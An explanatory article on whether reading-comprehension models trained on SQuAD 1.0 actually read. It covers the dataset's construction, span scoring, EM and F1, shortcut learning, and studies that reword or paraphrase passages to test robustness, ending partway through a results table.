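# Do reading-comprehension models trained on SQuAD 1.0 read the text? Shortcuts, and what rewording the answers reveals

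## What does SQuAD 1.0 ask a model to do, and what counts as a shortcut?

In natural language processing, reading comprehension is the task of answering questions about a given text. The Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD, is a large collection of such questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. A group at Stanford University released version 1.0 in June 2016, and for several years it was one of the most widely used tests of machine reading. In January 2018 a model passed the human score on one of its two official measures, and news outlets reported that computers now read better than people. Yet researchers have sharply lowered the scores of such models by changing a passage's wording in ways that would hardly trouble a person. Whether the models read the text or have learned a shortcut that usually gives the same answers depends first on what the dataset requires of them.

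### How Stanford built the dataset

Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) designed *SQuAD* to be big enough to train neural networks while still using questions written by people. Earlier hand-written datasets had at most a few thousand questions, and the very large ones were made by blanking out words automatically. The Stanford group ranked English Wikipedia articles by the links leading to them, drew 536 at random from the top 10,000, and split these into 23,215 paragraphs, leaving out pictures and tables. Each paragraph serves as a passage, the text in which the model must find the answer.

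Crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) then wrote the questions, for $9 an hour. They had about four minutes per paragraph to write up to five questions and highlight the shortest piece of text that answered each one. They could therefore see the answer while writing the question, and could borrow the paragraph's wording. Outside a dataset, people mostly ask questions because they don't know the answer, and they can't borrow wording from a text they haven't seen. The Stanford group tried to limit this borrowing by reminding workers to use their own words and blocking copying and pasting from the paragraph.

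The answer is always a span, a continuous stretch of words from the passage, and choosing one is called span extraction. For example, a passage on meteorology explains that precipitation "falls under gravity", and the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity". About a fifth of the answers are dates or other numbers, a third are names, and most of the rest are ordinary noun phrases such as "property damage". For each question held back for testing, the group collected at least two more answers from other workers. The annotators' answers are called gold answers, and a program scores the model against them.

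Studies use three different versions of SQuAD. Version 1.0 has 107,785 questions and was released on 16 June 2016, according to *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020). Version 1.1 is a cleaned copy. The cleaning included correcting stray spaces in answers and removing malformed answers, according to Miller and colleagues, who repeated the whole procedure to make new test sets. Version 1.1 has 87,599 training questions, 10,570 development questions and 9,533 test questions, which is 83 fewer in total than version 1.0. Rajpurkar and colleagues noted that one early model had similar results on both versions. The test questions are secret, so researchers who want to edit passages and see the effect use the development set.

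*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced version 2.0, which is a different task because it adds 53,775 questions that look answerable but are not, and a model must abstain on them. A strong system of the time scored 86% on version 1.1 and 66% on version 2.0 by F1, a word-overlap measure explained below. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

### How a model picks a span

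A passage of 150 words contains 11,325 possible spans. Most models avoid scoring each of them from scratch by predicting where the answer starts and where it ends. In *Machine Comprehension Using Match-LSTM and Answer Pointer*, Wang and Jiang (2016) compared this method with a model that picked the answer's words one after another. Predicting the start and end got 61.1% of answers exactly right on the development set, against 54.4% for picking word by word.

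Two models of this kind recur in the research on shortcuts, though both are now outdated. *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* (Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2016) introduced BiDAF, a network of about 2.6 million parameters that compares every passage word with every question word and uses the comparison in both directions. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a much larger model of the same name, with 110 or 340 million parameters. It first learns to fill in hidden words in books and in English Wikipedia, the source of SQuAD's passages, and then trains on SQuAD.

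The last step is easiest to see in BERT. The model takes in question and passage together and turns each passage word i into a vector Tᵢ, a list of numbers that depends on the word, its surroundings and the question. (Strictly, BERT works on pieces of words.) Training on SQuAD adds two further vectors, S for starts and E for ends. The probability that the answer starts at word i is

P(start = i) = exp(S·Tᵢ) / Σₖ exp(S·Tₖ)

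where the sum runs over all the words in the passage. The formula for the end is the same with E in place of S. During training the model adjusts its numbers so that the correct start and the correct end become more probable. To answer a question, it gives every span from i to j the score

score(i, j) = S·Tᵢ + E·Tⱼ, with j ≥ i

and outputs the span with the highest one. BiDAF multiplies the start probability by the end probability, which amounts to the same rule: the logarithm of a product is a sum, and the denominators are the same for every span in the passage.

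Adding start and end scores can select a slightly wrong span. One SQuAD passage says that Nikola Tesla moved to Karlovac "to attend school at the Higher Real Gymnasium", and a question asks why he went. Suppose "Gymnasium" is clearly the best end, with a score of 6.0, and the start scores are 5.1 for "to" and 5.0 for "attend". The span that begins with "to" wins by 11.1 to 11.0. These scores are invented, but Wang and Jiang's model did predict the phrase with "to", while the gold answer they print begins with "attend".

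A model of this design also cannot decline to answer, because some pair of words always has the highest score, even when the question was written for another passage. For version 2.0, Devlin and colleagues had to add a "no answer" marker in front of the text, which the model can select as both the start and end of its answer.

### Exact match and F1

SQuAD has two measures. Both ignore capital letters, punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match (EM) gives a prediction 1 if it is then identical to a gold answer and 0 if it is not. F1 gives partial credit for shared words:

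precision = shared words / words in the prediction

recall = shared words / words in the gold answer

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The Tesla prediction has seven words without "the", and the gold answer has six, all of which are in the prediction. Precision is 6/7 and recall is 6/6, so F1 is 12/13, or about 0.92. EM is 0. If another annotator had highlighted the phrase with "to" in it, the prediction would have scored 1 on both measures, because only the best-matching gold answer counts. A model's score on the dataset is its average over all questions, usually given as a percentage.

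An extra word lowers F1 more when the reference answer is short. If the reference answer is "gravity" and the model answers "under gravity", its precision is 1/2 and its F1 is 0.67, although a teacher would accept it.

### When models passed the human score

Rajpurkar and colleagues measured human performance by treating the second answer to each test question as a prediction and scoring it against the other answers. Their own best system was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that weighs features such as word overlap and grammatical links between question and sentence. It scored far below people, but it found the right sentence 79.3% of the time. It lost most of its points on where in the sentence the answer began and ended. The table below shows test-set results, with those for version 1.0 taken from their paper and those for version 1.1 from Stanford's public leaderboard.

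| System | Date | Version | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 2016 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 4.3 |
| Word overlap (sliding window) | 2016 | 1.0 | 12.5 | 19.7 |
| Logistic regression | 2016 | 1.0 | 40.4 | 51.0 |
| Human score | 2016 | 1.0 | 77.0 | 86.8 |
| BiDAF (single model) | November 2016 | 1.1 | 68.0 | 77.3 |
| Human score | (leaderboard) | 1.1 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| r-net+ (Microsoft) | 3 January 2018 | 1.1 | 82.7 | 88.5 |
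| nlnet (Microsoft) | 26 September 2018 | 1.1 | 86.0 | 91.7 |
| BERT (several models combined) | 5 October 2018 | 1.1 | 87.4 | 93.2 |
| ANNA (LG AI Research) | July 2021 | 1.1 | 90.6 | 95.7 |

Models passed the human EM in January 2018 and the human F1 in September. The January score was 82.650 against 82.304 for humans, a difference of about 33 questions out of 9,533. Microsoft called it a milestone but quoted one of its own research managers saying that people were still much better at the nuances of language. The press was less careful, and Fortune ran a Bloomberg report under the headline *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018). The report was about a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which had narrowly passed the human EM two days after Microsoft's.

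The human score is a low bar. It rose by more than five points of EM between the 2016 paper and the leaderboard, presumably because the answers were cleaner. Full Fact's *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018) pointed out that the workers had about 24 seconds per question. As an example of what counts as a human error, it cited a question about the home of the Scottish Parliament, for which one person marked "Edinburgh" and two others marked the Parliament building. Rajpurkar and colleagues conceded in 2018 that the original score probably underestimates people. When Miller and colleagues answered about 1,000 development questions themselves, after practising on 500 others, they reached an F1 of 95.1. The best models matched that score in May 2019, so the 2018 headline was premature, but by SQuAD's own measure models did catch up with people.

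### Shortcuts, and two ways to mishandle a change

The contest doesn't show how the models get their answers. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions. For SQuAD, an example would be the rule "if the question begins with 'when', pick the date in the passage closest to words from the question". This rule is right whenever the passage has a single date, but it can go wrong if someone adds another.

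A shortcut relies on a dataset-specific feature, which is a regularity of one dataset that predicts its answers without being part of the task. For example, if annotators nearly always highlighted two words, a model would gain by preferring two-word spans, even though answering questions doesn't require it. The 2016 logistic regression had features of this kind, the length and position of a span, and its F1 fell by only half a point without them. Experiments are needed to show whether SQuAD has regularities that help a model much more.

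Researchers look for shortcuts by changing the text and checking whether the prediction changes when it should. A model is oversensitive if it drops a correct prediction after an edit that keeps the meaning the same. For example, it may find the answer "Second World War" in a passage but miss it when the passage says "World War II" instead. A model is undersensitive if it doesn't react to a change that matters. Given a passage with "9–88 cm" as the sea-level projection in a Third Assessment Report, it may answer correctly about the third report but give the same figure when the question asks about the fourth. A model that relies on a few surface cues can have both faults, because it will fail when a harmless edit removes a cue and will miss any change of meaning that leaves the cues in place.

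Ordinary test questions rarely expose either fault. The Tesla passage also says that the classes "were held in German", and a question asks what language they were given in. German is the only language the passage mentions, so a model that looks for the name of a language near the word "classes" gets full marks, just like a model that understands the sentence.

Some evidence suggests that SQuAD demands more than this. In a hand-labelled sample of 192 questions, Rajpurkar and colleagues found that every question differed from its answer sentence in wording or grammar, and word overlap alone gets an F1 of only about 20. But a model can learn a rule that works much better than word overlap and still doesn't amount to reading. In 2018, Rajpurkar and colleagues traced part of the problem to the design of their own dataset. Because every question in version 1.1 has an answer in the passage, a model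 only has to choose the span that seems most related to the question, without checking that the text supports it.

New test questions of the same kind do little to reveal shortcuts. Miller and colleagues followed the original procedure to build a new test set, with new Wikipedia articles and new workers, and ran more than 100 SQuAD models on it. F1 changed by 1.5 points on average, so the high scores did not come from years of tuning to one test set. But the workers wrote the new questions while looking at the same kind of paragraph in the same interface, so a shortcut that worked on the old set would very likely work on the new one too.

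They also tested the models on passages from other sources. This is a distribution shift, meaning that the test data differs from the training data. The average model lost 3.8 points of F1 on New York Times articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews, while the human readers lost 3.0 at most. These drops are roughly what one would expect if the models had learned rules that fit little besides Wikipedia paragraphs, but a product review differs from an encyclopedia article in many other ways that could also matter. The differences the researchers could measure, such as the types of answer and the reasoning required, explained only a small part of the drop. Changing only a few words in a SQuAD passage narrows the possible causes much further.

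## How is an answer reworded, and how should the result be scored?

The narrowest edit, an answer-text perturbation, changes only the words of the answer inside the passage. If the new words still refer to the same thing, the edit is a rewording, and a model that reads the passage should still answer correctly. If they refer to something else of the same type, the edit is a renaming, and the model should return the new name. A clumsy edit can make a question unanswerable, and scoring against the original answers will mark correct predictions as errors, so a large fall in score may have little to do with how the model reads.

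### Which changes keep the meaning

| Kind of change | Original answer | New answer | Does the meaning stay the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alias | Saint Peter | Simon Peter | Yes, unless the question asks for a particular name |
| Synonym | second-largest | second-biggest | Yes, if the new word fits the sense used here |
| Number or date format | 19 October 1512 | October 19, 1512 | Yes |
| Longer paraphrase | to avoid trivialization | so that nobody would trivialize it | Usually, but details can go missing |
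| Renaming | Germany | Taiwan | No |

The Saint Peter and Germany examples come from *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021). Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues edited passages from Natural Questions, a dataset of questions people typed into a search engine. For an alias, their program looked up the answer in Wikidata, a public database of things and their names, and picked another name from the same entry. For a renaming, it drew a different answer of the same type from the dataset.

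The other three original answers are from SQuAD, where no single kind of edit works for every question. Names, about a third of the answers, may have aliases, and dates and other numbers can change format. Synonyms work for many common noun phrases (31.8% of answers, by Rajpurkar and colleagues' count) and adjective phrases (3.9%). Most verb phrases and clauses (another 9.2%) need a paraphrase. A test that uses only aliases therefore covers at most about a third of the dataset.

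Whether an alias keeps the meaning also depends on the question. Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (2021), in *What's in a Name?*, cite a SQuAD question about Everton football club's nickname. The answer is "the people's club", and the database they used lists "Everton F. C." as an alias. That name refers to the same club but isn't a nickname, so it doesn't answer the question. They suspect that such questions are common in SQuAD because the workers often wrote questions about the first paragraph of an article, which tends to list the subject's names.

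Synonyms are riskier, since most words have several senses. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang, 2022) found that four widely used methods of swapping words often produce replacements that are ungrammatical or change the meaning. One cause is that programs take words from WordNet, a database that groups synonyms by sense, without checking which sense the sentence uses. Databases also record looser relations than synonymy. *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019) describes a program that reworded SQuAD questions and answer sentences using such databases. It retrieved "America" as a synonym of "U.S." and "1790s" as an instance of "nineties", among other relations. "America" can usually replace "U.S.", but replacing "1790s" with "nineties" loses the century.

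### Making the edit

Suppose a passage contains the sentence "The factory closed after the Second World War and reopened in 1951", and the question is "After which war did the factory close?" The edit takes six steps.

1. Locate the answer. SQuAD stores the position of an answer's first character, counted from zero. If the passage starts with this sentence, "Second World War" is at position 29.
2. Rewrite it, here as "World War II".
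3. Repair the grammar. "After the World War II" is wrong, so "the" has to go.
4. Recompute the positions. The new answer starts at 25. Everything after it has moved eight characters to the left, so the answer "1951", which may belong to another question, now starts at 54 and no longer at 62.
5. Update the gold answers, so that "World War II" counts as correct.
6. Ask people who have not seen the original to answer the question from the new passage.

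The first step is harder if the passage mentions the answer more than once. Longpre and colleagues replaced every mention. This is essential in a renaming, because if the United States declares war on Taiwan in one sentence and on Germany in the next, the question has no clear answer. In a rewording, a leftover "Second World War" is harmless if the scorer accepts both forms.

Skipping the grammar repair can lower scores for reasons unrelated to the answer. The survey *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024) cites evidence that swapping one name for another can damage the surrounding grammar, and that this can make models do worse. Wrong answer positions matter less in a test, because the official scoring script compares only the text of the answers. But they make the edited passages unusable for training, since a model learns from the positions where answers start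 and end.

Programs can do most of the rewording, but only on some questions. In *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming*, Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2021) automated the renaming of people, organisations and places. Their program finds a name in the answer, identifies which part to replace (a first name, a surname, a city), draws a random substitute from a list, and puts it into the passage, the question and the gold answer. In SQuAD it found a suitable name in 2,613 of 10,507 questions. Because an unlucky draw could distort the result, they repeated the process five times and averaged the scores.

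The share of questions that can be edited affects how large a drop in score looks. If a model loses 20 points on a quarter of the questions and the tester reports the score for the whole dataset, the drop shrinks to 5 points. A fair comparison uses the model's scores on the original and edited versions of the same questions.

### Updating the gold answers

Suppose the tester skips step 5, and the model returns exactly the words that now stand in the passage.

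| Model's answer | Old gold answer | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May 1945 | May 12, 1945 | 0 | 1 |
| Second World War | World War II | 0 | 0.67 |
| eleven | 11 | 0 | 0 |

The model is right each time. The date gets full F1 credit because F1 ignores word order, the two names for the war get partial credit because they share two words out of three, and "eleven" and "11" get none because they share no words. If someone reworded every answer this way and kept the old gold answers, a perfect reader would get an EM of 0.

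F1 only partly solves the problem. The prediction "World War I" also shares two of three words with the gold answer "World War II" and scores 0.67, so the wrong war scores as high as a different name for the right one. Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) collected similar cases from SQuAD in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*. "P is not equal to NP" scores more than 0.8 where the answer is "NP is not equal to co-NP", which is a different claim. "Napoleon" scores 0 against "Napoleon's" because the scoring script deletes the apostrophe and treats "napoleons" as a different word.

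Adding the new wording to the gold answers fixes all three rows of the table. The number of gold answers also affects F1, because a prediction is scored only against the gold answer it matches best. Bulian and colleagues computed F1 on the development set with all the gold answers and then with one per question. BiDAF fell from 80.8 to 73.3, and Luke, then the leader on the SQuAD leaderboard, fell from 95.0 to 87.3. Replacing three gold answers with a single new one could therefore lower F1 by about 7.5 points even if the model reads just as well. The safe approach is to reword each original gold answer separately, keeping its boundaries.

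Si and colleagues measured how accepting aliases (other names for the same answer) affects scores on unedited passages. They looked up each gold answer in Freebase, another public database, and added every alias they found. For TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, they used a ready-made list from Wikipedia. Freebase had aliases for 32% of the SQuAD answers, and the average number of gold answers per question rose from 1 to 5.6. EM rose as follows.

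| Dataset | EM with one set of gold answers | EM with aliases added |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 18.9 | 19.6 |
| Natural Questions | 34.9 | 36.4 |
| TriviaQA | 49.9 | 54.7 |

The SQuAD scores are so low because the model had to find the right passage in Wikipedia before it could look for the answer. TriviaQA gained most from the aliases, since 93% of its answers are names or other entities. Aliases added only 0.7 points on SQuAD because its ordinary passages already use the wording of the gold answer. In a rewording test, the tester has removed that wording from the passage, so nearly every correct prediction depends on the aliases to be counted as correct.

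Si and colleagues looked at 50 SQuAD predictions that the added aliases had turned from wrong to right, and judged 47 of them correct. The aliases were much less reliable for finding new training passages. In a sample of 50 passages that contained an alias but not the original answer, 16 gave a wrong answer, and in 10 of these the question had asked for a different name of the same thing. Freebase also listed "France" as an alias of "Paris". A program that inserts aliases into SQuAD passages without checking them would probably spoil a fair number of questions in the same way.

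No list of names will contain every correct answer, so some researchers ask people whether the prediction is as good as the gold answer. Bulian and colleagues collected more than 23,000 such judgements on SQuAD. The raters saw the question and the passage, and accepted a prediction if it left out nothing important and added nothing misleading. They accepted the prediction in 55% of the pairs where it differed from the gold answer. By this standard, BiDAF answered 83.3% of the development questions correctly, although its EM was 71.6. Luke answered 96.8% correctly, with an EM of 89.8. EM understated the older model's accuracy by nearly 12 points and the newer one's by 7, so it can mislead even when two models are compared on the same passages.

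Human judgements are slow and expensive, but current language models can make most of them. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared several scoring methods with human annotators' verdicts on 1,288 answers. The correlation was 0.22 for EM, 0.40 for F1 and 0.85 for the best of three language models used as judges. EM did especially badly because the tested models wrote free-form answers and often added words, which span-extraction models do less. The judges were reliable on numbers but weaker on job titles. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) found that only 27 of 54 language models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

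For models that write freely, an easier method is to count a response as right if it contains any gold answer. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) did this in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, which tested language models on SQuAD passages that Wikipedia's editors had since revised. The method allows extra words, but still marks "eleven" wrong if the gold answer is "11". It worked for them because they kept only questions whose gold answers still appeared word for word in the revised passages. In a rewording test, it works only with updated gold answers.

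Strict matching still makes some scoring errors when both the old and the new name are accepted. Longpre and colleagues replaced answers with aliases, accepted either name, and then read 40 of the predictions that matched neither. In 16 of those, the model had given another form of the original answer.

### Checking that the question still has its answer

Correct scoring doesn't help if the edit has removed the answer. In *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2020) describe finding this problem while building AdvRACE, a set of altered questions based on the multiple-choice reading test RACE. They used a program to paraphrase the passages' sentences and gave 50 of the resulting questions to professional annotators, who could also choose "unanswerable" and give a reason. The annotators chose it for 15 questions. In 13 of these, key information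 had disappeared, and in the other two the text no longer made sense. The researchers left the paraphrases out of AdvRACE.

Without that check, the paraphrases would have looked like a successful test. Four models lost between 9 and 12 points on them. But suppose that 30% of the questions really were unanswerable and that the models could only guess there among four options. The best model, ALBERT, would then fall from 86.0 to about 68 even if it handled every sound paraphrase as well as the original. It actually scored 73.7. The spoiled questions could explain the entire drop, for ALBERT and for the other three models as well. (With a sample of 50, the true share of spoiled questions could be well below or above 30%.)

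Replacing a name with an alias does some damage to a passage, though less than paraphrasing whole sentences. Longpre and colleagues asked people to highlight the answer in 80 to 100 passages of each kind. People found the intended answer in 91% of the original passages and 80% of those with an alias, so it would be unfair to call a model fragile because its score fell by the same 11 points.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, advise against asking human judges whether two texts are similar, because a sentence with one crucial word replaced still looks similar. They asked instead whether the change preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 4 or more counts as agreement. The judges rated reviews in which two well-known programs had swapped synonyms until a model misjudged whether the review was positive. The average ratings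 were 3.28 for one program and 2.70 for the other. One of the programs had changed a "riveting" film to a "baffling" one. When Morris and colleagues allowed only closer synonyms and grammatical sentences, the share of successful attacks fell from over 80% to under 20%. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), people also tended to deny that the new word kept the meaning, whether or not they saw the sentence around it. Judging reviews is a different task from finding answers, but using such tools to reword SQuAD answers introduces the same kinds of mistakes.

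It also matters which examples people check. Edits that change the meaning are probably more common among the failures, because the correct answer may change too. In *Double Perturbation* (2021), another study of sentiment, a synonym swap kept the meaning in 85% of the original sentences, but in only 71% of the sentences that the researchers had constructed so that the swap would change the model's prediction. A random sample of edits can therefore look fine even when many of the apparent errors are not errors. Wu and colleagues had two annotators, with a third to settle disagreements, check 210 revised passages on which at least one model had lost a correct answer. The annotators found that people could still answer the question in 86% of them.

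### Counting losses and gains

Once the edits and the gold answers are sound, the simplest result is the difference between two scores. It hides a good deal. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly before the edit and 60 after it. Paired scoring follows each question through both versions:

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 55 | 25 | 80 |
| Wrong before | 5 | 15 | 20 |
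| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The model lost 25 correct answers and gained 5. The edit therefore changed the outcome for 30 questions, although the net drop was only 20. The gains also give an idea of how much of the change is noise. If the edits were as likely to help as to hurt, a split at least as uneven as 25 to 5 would occur about three times in 10,000. Chance is therefore a poor explanation here, though it would be a good one for 3 losses and 1 gain.

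Wu and colleagues found 85 distinct passage revisions, some of them vandalism, that turned wrong answers into right ones for at least two models. They counted a loss only if the model's prediction exactly matched a gold answer before the revision, and afterwards the model either gave an answer that shared no word with any gold answer or predicted that the question was unanswerable. This excludes cases in which the model merely adds or drops a word at the edge of the answer.

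Some studies, including that of Longpre and colleagues, look only at questions that the model got right at first. In the example, the model loses 25 of those 80, or 31%. This method can't show gains, because it leaves out the questions the model first got wrong. The same experiment therefore gives three correct figures: an absolute drop of 20 percentage points, a relative drop of 25% (20 out of 80), and a loss of 31% of the model's correct answers.

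Models can rank differently on absolute and relative drops. When Si, Yang and colleagues replaced the wrong options in RACE with new machine-written ones, BERT fell from 68.5 to 56.3 and ALBERT from 86.0 to 70.9. ALBERT lost more points (15.1 against 12.2), but BERT lost a slightly larger share of its original score (17.8% against 17.6%). The AdvRACE paper and Wu and colleagues both report relative drops, so their percentages can't be compared with point differences from other studies.

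### The control edit

A drop in score after a valid edit still doesn't show that the wording of the answer caused it, because any change to a passage might lower a model's score. A sound test therefore needs a control, an equally large change of the same kind outside the answer. In the factory example, the tester could replace "factory" with "plant" and leave "Second World War" alone. The control passages go through the same program, human check and paired scoring.

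The location of the control edit probably matters more than its exact size. Wu and colleagues found almost no correlation between the size of a revision and whether models failed on it, but its location made a clear difference. The revision had left the answer sentence untouched for 34.5% of the answerable questions that at least one model stopped getting right, compared with 71.5% of those that every model still got right. All of these passages still contained the gold answers, so changing the words around an answer seems to be enough to make a model miss it.

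A control edit three sentences away would therefore be too easy, and a drop that any change to the answer sentence might cause would be wrongly attributed to the answer's wording. A better control replaces other words in the answer sentence with words about as common as those in the new answer. If a model loses 20 points when the answer changes and 4 when the other words change, the answer's wording accounts for most of the fall. If it loses 20 and 17, the model is sensitive to changes in the sentence generally, and the answer's wording explains little of the fall.

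## How far do scores fall when the wording changes and the meaning does not?

No published study seems to reword only the answers in SQuAD 1.0 or 1.1 and report EM and F1. The nearest tests rewrite sentences or whole passages, and most keep only questions whose gold answers survive word for word. They therefore measure how well a model handles new wording around an answer, which an answer-only test would need as its control. The results range from almost no loss to the loss of half the score, mostly because the researchers chose questions in different ways. Most of these studies report relative drops.

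### Paraphrasing whole passages

An easy way to reword a passage is back-translation, in which a program translates each sentence into another language and then back into English. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2023), in *Are Machine Reading Comprehension Systems Robust to Context Paraphrasing?*, back-translated the SQuAD 1.1 development set using twelve languages. They kept a paraphrased passage only if at least one question still had all its gold answers in the new text, so the wording around those answers could change but the answers themselves could not.

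They first tested RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model with BERT's design but longer training. How far its scores fell depended heavily on the language. This table shows six of the twelve languages.

| Language used for back-translation | F1, original passages | F1, paraphrased passages | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 94.0 | 92.5 | 1.6% |
| French | 94.2 | 92.0 | 2.4% |
| Finnish | 94.6 | 90.2 | 4.7% |
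| Chinese | 94.4 | 86.1 | 8.8% |
| Vietnamese | 95.1 | 82.9 | 12.8% |
| Hindi | 95.3 | 76.1 | 20.1% |

With German, Italian, Dutch and Swedish, the model's score also fell by less than 2.5%. Since the model is the same in every row, the spread probably reflects differences between the translation programs more than the model's reading. Some paraphrases were clearly faulty. One turned "sideline reporter John Sutcliffe" into "side EPOR John Sutcliffe", and both annotators said the passage no longer answered a question about the sideline commentator.

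To find out how often this happened, Wu and colleagues sampled 247 questions that RoBERTa-large had answered correctly from the original passage but wrongly from the paraphrase. People could answer only 66 of them from the paraphrase. In 13 of those 66, the model's answer was also reasonable. For example, when asked where Kenya is located, it answered "on the equator" instead of "Africa". That left 53 real failures, or 21% of the sample. This figure is uncertain because the annotators often disagreed about whether a question still had an answer. Their agreement was 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

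If about a fifth of the failures were real for every language, the 20% drop for Hindi would shrink to about 4%, and the drop for Spanish to about a third of 1%. This correction is rough because the share surely differed between languages. Finnish, for instance, produced the most usable examples.

In *Beyond Static Synthetic Noise* (Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2026), the same three researchers tested many more models on whole-passage paraphrases, this time made without going through another language. Sixteen BERT-type models lost between 5.0% and 7.4% of their F1 on SQuAD 1.1. Among the language models, GPT-3.5 lost 3.6% and Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, lost 15.5%. These paraphrases had the same weakness as the translated ones. People correctly answered only 48% of a set of 50 SQuAD 2.0 questions that GPT-3.5 had stopped answering correctly after the paraphrasing.

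### Leaving the answer's sentence alone

In an earlier study, *Evaluating Neural Model Robustness for Machine Comprehension*, Wu (a different Wu), Arendt and Volkova (2021) tested BERT-large and a version of BiDAF with better word vectors (ELMo, which take a word's context into account). They changed the passages in three ways, keeping the edits away from the answer.

- For character changes, they replaced a quarter of the characters with look-alikes from other alphabets. People can't see the difference, but a computer treats them as different symbols.
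- For word changes, they replaced a quarter of the words with their nearest neighbours in GloVe, a collection of word vectors in which words from similar contexts lie close together.
- For sentence changes, a program paraphrased every sentence except those containing the answer.

The character and word changes also left the answer unchanged. The table shows the number of wrong answers on SQuAD for models trained on normal passages.

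| Change to the passage | BERT-large | BiDAF with ELMo | Meaning kept, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,732 | 3,732 | |
| Sentences paraphrased | 1,766 | 3,737 | 83% |
| Words replaced | 2,981 | 5,039 | 65% |
| Characters replaced | 4,028 | 7,879 | No visible change |

If the counts cover all 10,570 development questions, paraphrasing raised BERT's error rate by only 0.3 percentage points, while replacing words raised it by 12 points and replacing characters raised it by 22.

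For the last column, two annotators checked 100 altered passages. They judged that 17% of the paraphrased passages had changed in meaning, yet BERT made only 34 more errors. Damage to the rest of a passage apparently causes few extra errors as long as the sentence containing the answer is intact.

The larger increases are poor evidence about rewording. Nearest neighbours in GloVe are often not synonyms, and in one passage "microscopic conservative forces" became "insects conservative troops". Replacing characters with look-alikes leaves the wording the same to a human reader, but gives the model symbols that rarely appeared in its training data. Training can fix much of that problem. When half of BERT's training passages also contained look-alike characters, its errors fell from 4,028 to 1,931. The same treatment barely helped with replaced words (2,858 errors), and errors on paraphrases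 rose to 1,951.

Wu, Arendt and Volkova then used paraphrasing to attack the model. For each of 1,000 questions, they deleted the passage's words one at a time to find the five that most affected the model's confidence. They then had the program paraphrase the passage without those words, many of which also appeared in the question. F1 fell from 89.96 to 84.55, a relative drop of 6%.

This attack could rewrite the sentence containing the answer, and it did not always keep the meaning. One question asks who led the Denver Broncos with 105 receptions. In the original passage, Demaryius Thomas "led the team with 105 receptions for 1,304 yards". In the paraphrase, he "was leading a team of 1,304 yards", with no mention of the receptions. The model's answer changed to Emmanuel Sanders, the other player in the sentence. A careful reader could still identify Thomas, because Sanders has only 76 catches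 in the passage, but the paraphrase makes the question harder.

### Revisions by Wikipedia's editors

Human editors also reword passages, and they rarely produce phrases like "side EPOR". Wu and colleagues published the final version of their Wikipedia study in 2026. It covers 42 models: 16 of BERT's type, four sizes of Flan-T5 (a Google model trained to follow written instructions) and 22 chat-style language models.

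On SQuAD 1.1, the revisions lowered the F1 scores of the BERT-type models by between 0.2% and 1.0%. The largest drop for these models was 3.06%, for a version of ALBERT on the answerable questions in SQuAD 2.0. All 16 models lost more on those questions than on SQuAD 1.1, presumably because a SQuAD 2.0 model may abstain when a revision slightly lowers its confidence in a correct answer, whereas a SQuAD 1.1 model will often still pick the right span.

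The failures in this test are also more trustworthy, because people could still answer the questions in 86% of the sampled failures, compared with about a quarter (66 of 247) for back-translation. Of the 29 questions that people missed, 26 were deliberately unanswerable ones from version 2.0, which can fool people even with the original passage.

Revisions are not always pure rewordings, though. Editors mostly polished the language or added new material, which can supply a wrong answer. One SQuAD passage lists well-known business graduates of the University of Chicago, and a question asks which chief executive (CEO) of Goldman Sachs is among them. The answer is Jon Corzine. A revised version adds several names, including Jon Winkelreid, "CEO of TPG Group and former COO of Goldman Sachs". GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta, both switched from Corzine to Winkelreid. The new entry has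 "CEO" and "Goldman Sachs" close together, but the CEO title refers to TPG Group. The models misread the passage because the revision added a competing answer. The wording of the original facts had not changed.

Wu and colleagues also compared edited passages that made at least one model fail with edited passages that every model handled. Polishing, added facts, simplification and vandalism were each about as common in one group as in the other, so the kind of edit mattered much less than its location.

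### Tests built from failures

The drops of more than 40% come from a test that consists entirely of one model's failures. After the human check of the 247 back-translated questions, Wu and colleagues wanted a larger set of paraphrases that a model fails on but a person does not. Checking all of RoBERTa-large's failures by hand would have taken too long, so they had GPT-3.5 sort them, using only the five languages for which GPT-3.5's labels had agreed best with the human ones. The final set has 158 questions about 150 passages, and they tested six models on it.

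| Model | Original passages (EM / F1) | Paraphrased passages (EM / F1) | Relative drop in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 88.6 / 92.6 | 44.3 / 54.2 | 41.5% |
| DeBERTa-large | 89.2 / 93.6 | 41.1 / 49.7 | 46.8% |
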